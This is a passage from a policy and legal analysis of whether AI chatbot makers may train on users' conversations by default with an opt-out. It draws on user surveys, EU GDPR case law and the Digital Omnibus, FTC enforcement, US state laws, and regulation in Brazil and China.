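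Tran and colleagues asked only about hypothetical cases, and their participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general. When Swiss researchers asked chatbot users to donate real conversations to an academic project, about nine in ten agreed. Tran and colleagues' scenarios also concern passing conversations to somebody else, and people may mind less if a company trains on its own users' chats. Elsewhere in the survey, the same participants were on average willing (a rating of 63) to give chatbots access to their chat history in exchange for more personalised answers. Training falls somewhere between passing chats to somebody else and personalisation, because the company already has the chats but uses them mostly for other people's benefit.

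### Concern and disclosure

Tran and colleagues' participants said they cared about the privacy of their chats, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they disagreed that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. Researchers call this mismatch the privacy paradox. A company might argue that what people do is better evidence than what they say.

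Sharing private details is good evidence that people want help with private matters. The tenant mentioned her son's asthma because it strengthened her letter. A participant in Malki and colleagues' study who worked hard to leave out personal details found the answers "too generic". But sharing something to get a useful answer implies nothing about whether the company may train on it.

Some people may also share more than they realise. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) point out that people who upload whole emails or contracts for a chatbot to summarise may overlook how sensitive the contents are. The tenant may not have thought about what else was in her landlord's email when she pasted it in.

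Whether people opt out of training depends partly on what they lose by doing so and whether they can find the option. In 2023, when OpenAI still tied chat history to training, users who wanted to refuse training but keep their history had to submit a separate form. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), 18 of 19 users found the switch in the settings that turned off both, but none found the form.

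The best evidence that users would not mind training comes from Malki and colleagues, who asked how concerned people were about each of the ten situations. Training worried them least, with 73.9% not at all or only slightly concerned and 9% quite or very concerned. But a DuckDuckGo poll found that 58% of Americans were uncomfortable with companies training on their conversations. Training may have looked mild in Malki and colleagues' survey because the list also included data leaks and a chatbot that tricks people into revealing their bank details. It may have looked worse in DuckDuckGo's poll because that poll also covered courts and company employees reading people's chats.

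About 30% of the same British participants were quite or very concerned about one possible result of training, that information could remain in a model after the original had been deleted. That was more than three times as many as were that concerned about training itself. A company that wants to know whether its users accept training would therefore need to tell them what it involves before asking.

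General attitudes are also a poor guide to how someone will answer a particular question. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested this with the answers of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including Tran and colleagues'. They gave nine language models information about each person's background, experience with AI and stated privacy attitudes, and had them predict that person's answers about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, and stated attitudes were often not the most useful predictor. The models may be bad at this, and the answers were mostly self-reports, not observed behaviour. Still, a company that knows whether its users worry about privacy knows little about whether a given user would agree to training.

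Others do nothing because they have given up. In Kwesi and colleagues' study, 59 of 354 participants doubted that any privacy control could protect them, and a participant in Malki and colleagues' study said that "not using the app doesn't even protect you". Malki and colleagues warn that such resignation is easy to mistake for a lack of concern. People who think this way have little reason to look for the training switch.

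## European regulators and courts

Under European law, the tenant's silence cannot count as consent, but the company may be able to train on her letter without her consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data, including consent and legitimate interest. A company that relies on legitimate interest does not need her agreement, but it has to show that its reasons outweigh her interests. A good opt-out helps it do so.

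### Silence and preset boxes

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of what a person wants, made by a statement or another clear action. Recital 32, an explanatory passage accompanying the law's articles, rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as consent.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this standard in its Planet49 judgment of October 2019. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies to track the entrant. The judges thought it practically impossible to tell whether someone who left the box ticked had agreed, since they might not have read the text beside it or even noticed it. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent to the cookies either.

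Simmons also worries about people who miss the question, but he thinks board members who understood the chairman's question and kept quiet had consented. Under the GDPR, their silence would not count as consent, even though they understood the question.

Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, with its preset toggle and a large button that also accepted new terms, looks a lot like Planet49's page. A company that showed Europeans such a screen could hardly claim that they had consented to the training. In a 2020 case about the phone company Orange Romania, the Court of Justice added that a company must be able to prove that the customer actively agreed. Orange's staff had ticked the consent box before customers signed, and customers who refused consent had to fill in another form.

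### The three-step test

Google and GitHub therefore cite legitimate interest for training on Europeans' ordinary chats and coding sessions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this ground applies to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024. A company has to pass three steps:

1. It has a lawful interest that is clearly stated and real rather than speculative.
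2. It needs the personal data, because no less intrusive method would achieve the same end.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

Most AI companies should pass the first step. The Board's examples of legitimate interests include developing a conversational agent to assist users, and the Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024 that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate.

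That judgment makes the second step harder. It concerned the Dutch lawn tennis association, which had sold its members' details to sponsors. The judges observed that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed to the sale. An AI company can ask its users just as easily. It might argue that too few would agree, or that those who agreed would be unrepresentative, but a national court could accept this only if the company had evidence from asking its users, or at least a sample of them.

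The third step depends heavily on what people expect. The Board tells regulators to consider whether the data was public, how the person and the company are connected, where the data came from, and what the model might later do. According to the Board, people do not necessarily expect training just because a privacy policy mentions it, and Grosse and Ebert's survey of British chatbot users suggests that many do not expect it. Children's interests weigh more. The glossary of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, singles them out in its definition of the balancing exercise.

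The Court of Justice has come close to this question once, in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority. Meta had combined people's activity on Facebook with data from other websites and apps, and justified this partly as product improvement. The court did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing and users' reasonable expectations. Training on chats with one assistant is a narrower practice than tracking people across the web, so a company could distinguish its case. But the judgment does not help a company that relies on "improving our services" and a notice few people see.

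The Board's opinion is guidance and does not bind courts, though regulators are likely to follow it. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to an earlier Board opinion because that opinion had no binding legal effects.

### What an objection can do

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object when a company uses their data under legitimate interest. They must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling reasons that override theirs. Only an objection to direct marketing takes effect without a reason.

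A training setting that anyone can turn off without giving a reason therefore offers more than the GDPR's ordinary right to object. The Board counts an unconditional opt-out, available from the start, among the measures that can tip the balance in a company's favour. It also suggests leaving time between collecting the data and training on it, so that people can object, and letting people report personal details that a model reproduces. A measure counts in the company's favour only if it goes beyond what the GDPR already requires.

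On this approach, an opt-out should count for less in the balancing test if a thumbs-up can override it, and for nothing if the tenant has never heard of it. Article 21 also requires a company to tell people about the right to object no later than its first communication with them, "clearly and separately from any other information". A line in a long privacy policy does not meet that requirement, nor does a setting called "Keep Activity" unless a separate message explains it.

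### Meta and the public posts

In May 2024 Meta began telling Europeans that it would train its models on their Facebook and Instagram content from 26 June. The Vienna privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The Irish regulator then asked the Board for the guidance that became Opinion 28/2024.

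In April 2025, Meta put forward a revised plan covering adults' public posts and comments, along with what people typed to its assistant, Meta AI. On 21 May, the Irish regulator said that after its review Meta had improved its notices, given people longer to respond, made the objection form easier to use, and strengthened its methods for removing identities and filtering data. The regulator also required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked.

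This was not a ruling that the training was lawful. The Data Protection Commission distinguishes supervision from formal inquiries and describes supervision as a voluntary, "engagement-driven" model that lets it influence products before launch. Supervision can improve a notice quickly, but it doesn't produce a decision that anyone can challenge in court.

A German court did examine the plan. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order against Meta, and on 23 May 2025 the judges refused. They accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but milder way to pursue it, since it needed large amounts of data and could not practically anonymise all of it. On the balance, they stressed that:

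- Meta would use only public data that search engines could also find
- it had announced the plan in 2024 and informed users through its apps
- users could object or make their posts private
- Meta would strip out names, email addresses and similar identifiers

The judges acknowledged that the data would include details about minors and other third parties. Meta began training on 27 May.

The judgment is the most useful precedent so far, but it came from a quick preliminary examination, and the Court of Justice has not considered the question. Another court might also decide differently on points that noyb has raised. In a warning letter to Meta, noyb argued that the company could have asked for consent and that a fraction of its users would have supplied enough data. It added that if Meta publishes its models for anyone to download, the company cannot recall them when someone later asks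 it to erase their data. The argument about asking first is the stronger one, because the Court of Justice had made the same point about the tennis association.

### From public posts to private chats

Meta's plan also covered conversations with Meta AI, but the Cologne judges' main reasons do not fit such conversations well.

| Consideration | Adults' public posts | Conversations with an assistant |
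|---|---|---|
| Who can already read the text | Anyone, including search engines | The user, the company and sometimes its reviewers |
| What the writer expects | Strangers may read and copy it | An answer |
| How to stay out of training | Object, or make the posts private | Object, or use a temporary chat |
| Sensitive details | Mostly ones the writer chose to publish | Often ones the writer would not publish |

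The tenant's letter is already private, so she cannot protect it by making it private. Her interests are therefore stronger than those of someone whose restaurant review is on a public page.

Two considerations favour the AI company. It has a direct relationship with the user and can show her a notice, which a developer collecting text from the open web cannot do. And someone typing to an AI system in 2026 might be less surprised that her text is used to train AI than someone who posted holiday photographs in 2010 would be to learn that the photographs were. The strength of the second argument depends on surveys like those in the previous section, which give it little support.

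In May 2024 the Board's ChatGPT taskforce, a group of regulators investigating OpenAI, published preliminary views on users' prompts, uploads and feedback. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest and offered an opt-out. The taskforce did not reject this, but it wanted users to be "clearly and demonstrably informed" that their content may be used for training, and it treated such information as a factor in the balancing test. "Demonstrably" puts the burden on the company, which would need evidence that users know, not just a record of having published a policy.

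A company seems to have a reasonable case for training on ordinary chats if it shows every European user a separate, plain message and lets them refuse without giving a reason, but a company that relies on an opt-out setting that is hard to find has a poor case. If either company collected a chat only to answer the user and later decided to train on it, purpose limitation requires it to show that training is compatible with the original purpose, taking account of the context, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person.

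### Health and other sensitive data

Legitimate interest is not enough for some kinds of data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from using data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other matters unless a listed exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that the person has manifestly made public, which can include a public post about their own illness but not a private question about a son's asthma.

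In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set. The Cologne judges avoided this result for Meta. For other people's details in users' posts, they applied reasoning that the Court of Justice had developed for search engines, on which the ban takes effect when the affected person complains. But search engines index pages that somebody else has published, whereas an assistant's maker receives a user's health question directly and decides whether to put it in a training set.

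Opinion 28/2024 does not cover Article 9, so the Board has left this gap open. Companies rely mainly on filters, which can miss things. If a company trained on ten million chats, one in twenty mentioned somebody's health, and the filter caught 99% of those, 5,000 would still get through. On a plain reading of Article 9, an opt-out cannot justify training on these chats, because the article requires explicit consent and the people concerned have at most not objected.

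### Grok, LinkedIn, Italy and Britain

The Irish regulator acted more forcefully against X over Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built and X offers to its users. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the model. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between May and August, and the case ended. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. Unlike supervision, an inquiry can end in a fine or a binding order, though Irish inquiries of this size usually take years.

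LinkedIn turned on AI training by default in September 2024 but left out the EU, and it suspended the plan for Britain after the British regulator raised concerns. A year later it announced that, from 3 November 2025, it would train on European and British members' profiles and public posts under legitimate interest, with an opt-out. The Dutch regulator urged members to object before that date, warning that they would lose control of their data once it was in a model. The change then took effect. LinkedIn says it does not train on private messages.

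The Italian case is closest to the tenant's situation because it concerned ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the service in March 2023. To lift the block, it required OpenAI to rely on consent or legitimate interest for training and to give both users and non-users a way to object. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained on people's data before identifying an adequate legal ground. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. The fine is therefore a weak precedent, and it did not establish that legitimate interest would have failed as a ground.

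Britain kept the GDPR's rules on consent and legitimate interest after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded in 2024 that legitimate interest was the only realistic ground for training on text collected from the web. When Meta resumed training on British users' public posts that September, the ICO said that it had not approved the plan and that Meta had to show it was complying. A 2025 act exempts a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime, from the balancing test, but AI training isn't one of them. Barczentewicz adds that the ICO now has a legal duty to weigh privacy against innovation and competition, which may make it more willing to accept a well-run opt-out.

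### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the article, developing and operating AI systems could count as a legitimate interest, subject to necessity and a balancing test. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the safeguards as data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object. The proposal still required consent wherever another EU or national law explicitly required it, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

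The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, published a joint opinion on 11 February 2026. They were open to the AI provision if it came with safeguards, but objected more strongly to other parts of the package, especially a narrower definition of personal data. In White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warns that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

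The proposal then went to the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, and the AI provision changed several times.

| Text | Legitimate interest for AI | Right to object |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | New Article 88c | Unconditional |
| Council draft, 15 April 2026 | Article 88c dropped | Ordinary right under Article 21 |
| Council draft, 21 May 2026 | Only in a recital | Ordinary right under Article 21 |
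| Council position, 21 October 2026 | New Article 88bis | Ordinary right under Article 21, for all AI processing |

Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the April draft as settling the matter. But in May the Cypriot government, which was chairing the talks, put much of the Commission's wording into a recital, which guides interpretation without being binding. The wording also became weaker. Barczentewicz points out that under the Commission's text AI processing "may be pursued for" legitimate interests, but under the recital it only "may be regarded as" serving them.

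He supported the Commission's version as a bargain that gave developers a clear legal ground and the public a right to object without giving a reason. He argued that both were gone by May. Ireland took over the chair in July, and the October position restored the developers' legal ground as Article 88bis but not the public's right to object without giving a reason.

White quotes the Council's summary, which refers to "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal data" and the "need to maintain appropriate safeguards". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that Article 88bis allows companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, and that safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever the legal ground. The Council dropped the Commission's demand for extra transparency, so the GDPR's general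 duties to inform people would apply.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much this changes. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the position a "digital expropriation of Europeans", and the group argues that AI processing would become lawful automatically. It also complains that the safeguards in Article 88bis only repeat existing duties. ETUCE, the teachers' union federation, argues more carefully in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), which is based on a leaked September draft. It fears that naming AI in the law would create a presumption that such processing has great social value, and so tilt the balance against students and staff.

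noyb overstates the point about automatic lawfulness. Cornelißen explains that the balancing test would survive, because it is part of the article on which 88bis relies. But noyb is right about the safeguards. Under Opinion 28/2024 a company gets no credit for measures the law already requires, and a right to object that people must justify is one of those. Someone who simply dislikes the idea of training on her letters would have had an absolute right to refuse under the Commission's text, while under the Council's she would have to explain her situation. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned in March that even the Commission's version could leave the right to object ineffective in practice. It accepts legitimate interest as a ground where companies apply the three-step test properly.

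Supporters of the Commission's article mostly want legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the article as a real gain because legal doubt has held back European AI development. The law firm Noerr writes in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that relying on consent is barely workable. Industry groups wrote in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital alone would not give businesses the certainty they need and could lead countries to interpret the law differently.

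These complaints are fair for training on web text, where a developer has no way to contact the people concerned. They are weaker for chats, because the developer already has users' accounts and email addresses and can show notices on screen. The gain in legal certainty may also be small. A legal newsletter from June, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), notes that companies can already rely on legitimate interest, and that the outcome would still depend on the data, the purpose and the risks in each case.

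Some compliance professionals oppose the change, even though it might simplify their work. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, of whom 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but the respondents would know what it costs a firm to comply with the present rules.

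The package would also relax the ban on processing sensitive data. The Council accepts an exception for details that end up in training data incidentally and as a residue. As Cornelißen describes it, a company could not collect such details on purpose and would have to delete any it found or, if it could not, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the May draft did not extend the exception to prompts. If the final law keeps that limit, the exception would help a developer whose web data happens to include a health forum, but not one that trains on the question about the inhaler.

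The Council's new cookie rules are in some ways more protective than its AI rules. People could refuse cookies with one click, and a website would have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. No similar rules cover requests to train AI on chats. The Council also rejected the Commission's plan for a browser-wide signal, although a single choice for the whole browser served users best in the cookie experiment by Farronato and colleagues.

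Reports differ on Germany's part in the October vote. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both may be right, since Germany's reported reasons for voting no were the lack of an impact assessment and weak protection for trade secrets, and German proposals that noyb published in September would have eased companies' duties further.

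The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Its camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). One of the two members leading the file, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, has been openly sceptical of special rules for AI. Parliament, Council and Commission then have to agree on one text, and any part of it could still change. Parliament could, for example, ask to restore the Commission's unconditional right to object. Until then the existing GDPR applies, and a company that trains on Europeans' chats cannot rely on a new article to help it pass the three-step test.

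## Regulators in the United States, Brazil and East Asia

An American company does not need the legal ground that the GDPR would require to train on the tenant's letter, because US federal law permits the use of personal data unless a particular statute forbids it. Those statutes cover hospitals, banks and websites for young children, among others, but not AI assistants in general.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

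The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap with a law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects her decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm.

A deception case usually starts from something the company told people, so it is harder to bring against a company that promised little. If the company's policy has always mentioned training, a user who never read it will struggle to show that the company misled her. An unfairness case could go further. The company would answer that she could have avoided any harm by opening the settings, and the FTC could reply that few users seem to know they can opt out. But the FTC would still have to show substantial harm, which is hard when the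 letter is one among millions and may never resurface. An opt-out with an honest policy is therefore probably lawful under federal law.

Most FTC cases end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order without admitting that it broke the law. The order binds only that company, though lawyers elsewhere use it to judge what the agency will tolerate.

### Changing the terms after collecting the data

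The FTC's most useful rule for AI training comes from its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses. The company had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with their children's ages and genders, to marketers. Two months later it rewrote its policy to allow this, and it kept renting information it had collected under the old one. The FTC charged that applying the new policy to old information was unfair, and that failing to tell customers about the change was deceptive.

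Gateway gave up only the $4,608 it had earned, but the settlement barred it from sharing anything it had collected under the old policy unless customers first opted in. That went beyond the old policy, which had promised customers only a chance to opt out if the terms changed.

Facebook's case applied the same idea to privacy settings. In December 2009 the site made public some details that users may have marked as private, such as their lists of friends, without warning them or asking first. In 2011 the FTC announced a settlement that required Facebook to get "affirmative express consent" before making changes that overrode users' privacy preferences. The FTC (2012) made the order final the next year. The FTC (2019) later announced a $5 billion penalty because Facebook had violated the order by deceiving users about how much control they had over their information.

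In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that adopting looser data practices, such as training AI on customers' data, may be unfair or deceptive if customers are told only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. It isn't clear from this phrase whether an open announcement would be enough. Staff also wrote, more strictly, that a business cannot unilaterally go back on its privacy commitments after collecting the data. The Gateway order supports the stricter reading for data already collected, since it required opt-in consent as well as notice. For data collected after the change, a company that announces the change openly faces little risk under either statement.

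The warning is a staff blog post from the previous administration, but it still seems to stand. Slides for lawyers from Privacy Security Academy (2025), which sort the FTC's AI guidance into "in" and "out", list it as "in". A 2026 case also suggests that the agency's position has not changed. According to the FTC, the dating app OkCupid gave an outside company access to the data of millions of users, contrary to its privacy promises. Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing* identifies the company as Clarifai, an AI firm with financial ties to OkCupid's founders, and reports that the settlement included no fine. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* describes the case as another example of the FTC using its power over deception in the absence of a comprehensive federal privacy law.

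ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* interprets the case as a turn away from the broad unfairness claims of the Biden years. The FTC had called Gateway's use of old data under new terms unfair, and had alleged deception only over its false promises and its silence about the change. If the agency now prefers deception cases, it is less likely to use the unfairness part of the Gateway rule, which would cover a company that openly changes its terms and applies them to old chats.

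### What the rule means for a resumed chat

The tenant began her housing chat in March 2025 and reopened it under Anthropic's new terms. By the Gateway standard, the company needs her express agreement before it trains on what she wrote in March.

It is doubtful that the pop-up obtained that agreement. Recent FTC orders define affirmative express consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement that follows a clear disclosure outside the terms of service. Accepting broad terms that also cover unrelated matters does not count, nor does agreement obtained through a manipulative screen. A user who pressed the large "Accept" button and left the preset toggle alone has a good argument that she never gave such consent. Anthropic could reply that the line about training was a separate disclosure on the same screen and that she chose to reopen the chat afterwards, which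 is a fair answer if she read the line.

No order of this kind binds Anthropic, so the FTC would have to bring a new case, with an uncertain outcome. Anthropic could avoid the dispute by training only on messages that people wrote after they answered the question. GitHub faces less risk because its new terms cover only interaction data from 24 April 2026 onwards.

### Orders to delete data and models

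The FTC can also seek the deletion of models and algorithms a company has developed with users' data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on. According to the FTC, it switched the feature on automatically for everyone outside three American states and the European Union, and gave those users no way to turn it off. Everalbum could evidently set a different default when it wanted to. The final order in 2021 required it to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

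Two years later the agency stopped short of that in a case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings for years, failed to honour parents' requests to delete them, and used the unlawfully kept data to improve Alexa. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to delete certain recordings and location data. The order also barred Amazon from creating or improving any data product with data that people had asked it to delete. The agency's announcement does not mention deleting a model.

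The Alexa remedy seems more likely for a large language model. Everalbum's algorithms came from its users' pictures, so deleting the algorithms removed roughly what the company had wrongly gained. A chat model learns from an enormous amount of text, and wrongly used chats would be a tiny part of it. Deleting the model would also take it away from everyone who relies on it. An order about future training would leave the tenant's letter in the existing model but stop the company from using it again.

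### Children's data and the October subpoenas

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is the main federal law that requires consent to collect personal data online. Websites for children under 13, and sites whose operators know a user is under 13, must get a parent's consent before collecting the child's information. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) tightened the requirements for notice, deletion and storage. According to Mondaq's *FTC finalizes amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule*, the changes took effect on 23 June 2025 and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

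In its commentary on the new rule, the FTC said that passing a child's information to third parties to train AI is not integral to a website and requires separate consent, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). A parent who lets a child use a homework site has therefore not agreed to let the site send the child's essays to an AI developer.

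The commentary does not cover two large groups. The law does not protect teenagers 13 and older, although several assistants accept them. It also covers only information that a site collects *from* a child, so it does not help the tenant's son, because his mother typed the details about his asthma.

In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed records from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* and CBS News reported the same day in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Most of the attention went to safety incidents, but The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026), which relays the Axios report, also lists privacy policies among the records the agency wants. A subpoena is a demand for documents, not an accusation. If the agency compares old promises with later practice, as it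 did with Gateway, it will have to consider what happened to chats that people began under earlier terms.

### California and Connecticut

About twenty US states have general privacy laws. California's is the best known and gives residents two rights to opt out, neither of which applies well to AI training.

The first lets people stop a business from selling or sharing their personal information. Selling means passing it to another company for money or anything else of value, and sharing means passing it on for advertising that follows people from site to site. A company that trains its own model on its own users' chats does neither. Kraczon and Sherman searched company homepages for the forms people use to exercise this right, but submitting one would not have kept the tenant's letter out of training. From 2027 California will require browsers to offer a signal that sends this refusal to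 every site at once, but the signal won't stop a company from training on its own users' chats either.

The second right lets people restrict the use of sensitive information, including health details and the contents of messages meant for someone other than the business. It does not apply when a business uses the information to maintain or improve its own service, or when the business isn't trying to infer anything about the person. A company could plausibly claim both exceptions for training. In 2024 California's privacy agency proposed letting people opt out of having their personal information used to train certain automated systems, but it removed that right before adopting the rules in 2025.

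The tenant's best argument in California rests on another part of the law, which requires a business to get consent before using personal information unless the use is consistent with what people reasonably expect or compatible with the context in which the business collected it. Under the regulations, businesses must consider their relationship with the person, the nature of the information, and how clearly they explained the use. Someone who asks for help with a letter might well expect the company to keep a copy but not to train on it. The surveys would support the tenant's argument, and a prominent notice would support the company's.

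If consent is necessary, California is strict about how a company gets it. Agreement does not count as consent if the company obtains it through a dark pattern, an interface that has the substantial effect of impairing a user's choice. Refusing must not take longer than agreeing, and accepting a broad set of terms is not enough. In 2025 Honda paid $632,500 to settle claims that included a complaint that its cookie tool required two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them. A preset toggle under an "Accept" button would have trouble passing these tests. But the tests apply only to consent that the law requires and to requests it entitles people to make. If training is an expected use, the company needs no consent, and the state's rules on dark patterns may not cover its training switch.

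Connecticut has the most direct rule on notice. Since 1 July 2026, companies there must state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. This is better than saying they "may use your content to improve our services", although few people open privacy notices. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information, but neither state's rule gives anyone a way to refuse.

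Connecticut's law, like most of the other state laws, also requires consent before a company processes sensitive data such as a health condition, which makes these laws stricter than California's on this point. But many of them allow internal research to develop or improve products, and a company could try to argue that training qualifies. When a company changes its practices for data it already holds, Connecticut requires it to notify the people affected and give them a reasonable chance to withdraw. This is weaker than the Gateway rule, because people who miss the notice remain included.

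### Bills in Congress and private lawsuits

Some members of Congress have tried to make opt-in the national rule. The AI CONSENT Act, which Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján introduced in 2024, would have required online platforms to get express, informed consent before training AI on customers' data. It lapsed with that Congress. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would let people sue companies for training on their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent. Congress has not enacted it. The most important difference between the bills is the right to sue, because most state privacy laws leave enforcement to officials.

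Without such a right, people who object to training have to rely on older laws. In January 2025 a LinkedIn subscriber sued the company, claiming it had shared customers' private messages with others to train AI. The plaintiff dropped the case within days, after LinkedIn provided evidence that it had not used private messages this way.

A case against Google has gone further on a different legal theory. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon claimed that Google's call-centre software listened in on their calls, violating a California wiretapping law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Google argued that it was only a tool of the company they had called, much like a tape recorder. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it did so.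 The judge did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

The tenant could not easily make this argument. The callers thought they were talking to Verizon, whereas she wrote to the assistant's maker, and a wiretapping law generally does not stop people from hearing what others tell them. The argument fits better where a business puts another company's assistant on its website and the other company keeps the right to train on customers' messages.

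### Brazil's order against Meta

Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR and includes legitimate interest, but not for sensitive data. In July 2024 the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' public posts and set a fine of 50,000 reais, about $9,000, for each day it disobeyed. The authority had four main objections:

- Meta relied on legitimate interest although the posts could contain sensitive data
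- it had not explained the change clearly
- it made objecting too difficult
- it used children's and teenagers' data without proper safeguards

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta accepted a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and let people without accounts object. It also agreed not to train on the data of under-18s while the authority's case continued.

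Brazil's regulator accepted an opt-out for adults once each user was due to get an individual message and a working form. This is close to the system of letters that Saunders defends for organ donation. Meta could have offered the emails and the simpler form from the start, but did so only after a suspension backed by daily fines. The order concerned posts that anyone could read, so the maker of an AI assistant could not assume that the same terms would be enough for private chats.

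### China's four clicks

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of legitimate interest. Companies mostly rely on consent, and the law requires separate consent for sensitive information, such as medical details or anything about a child under 14.

A Chinese national standard for AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the final text. Under the standard, a service that trains on what users type must give them a convenient way to turn this off. If the option is in a menu, users should need no more than four clicks to reach it from the main screen. The service must also prominently disclose that it collects the text for training and how to opt out.

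The four-click limit is more exact than any other limit on effort described here, and anyone with a phone can check it. But the cookie experiments suggest that four clicks is still a lot, and people have to know that an opt-out exists before they can look for it. The duty of prominent disclosure therefore probably matters more than the click limit.

Elsewhere the standard seems to require much more than an opt-out. Before training on data that contains personal information, a provider must obtain the consent of the people concerned, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. Providers should also keep records showing that users authorised the use of their input. Under the standard, an assessor can check this by sampling at least 10% of such data, or at least 1,000 items, and looking for an authorisation record for each item. Read literally, the standard would require the landlord's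 consent to training on his email.

Companies have adopted a weaker practice. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on user data by default and let people opt out, in line with the national standards. Providers presumably treat acceptance of their terms as consent and the opt-out switch as a way to withdraw it. CSET's editors doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition in the industry. The standard is also only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, although it supports the registration process for public AI services. Its drafters include Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which run such services.

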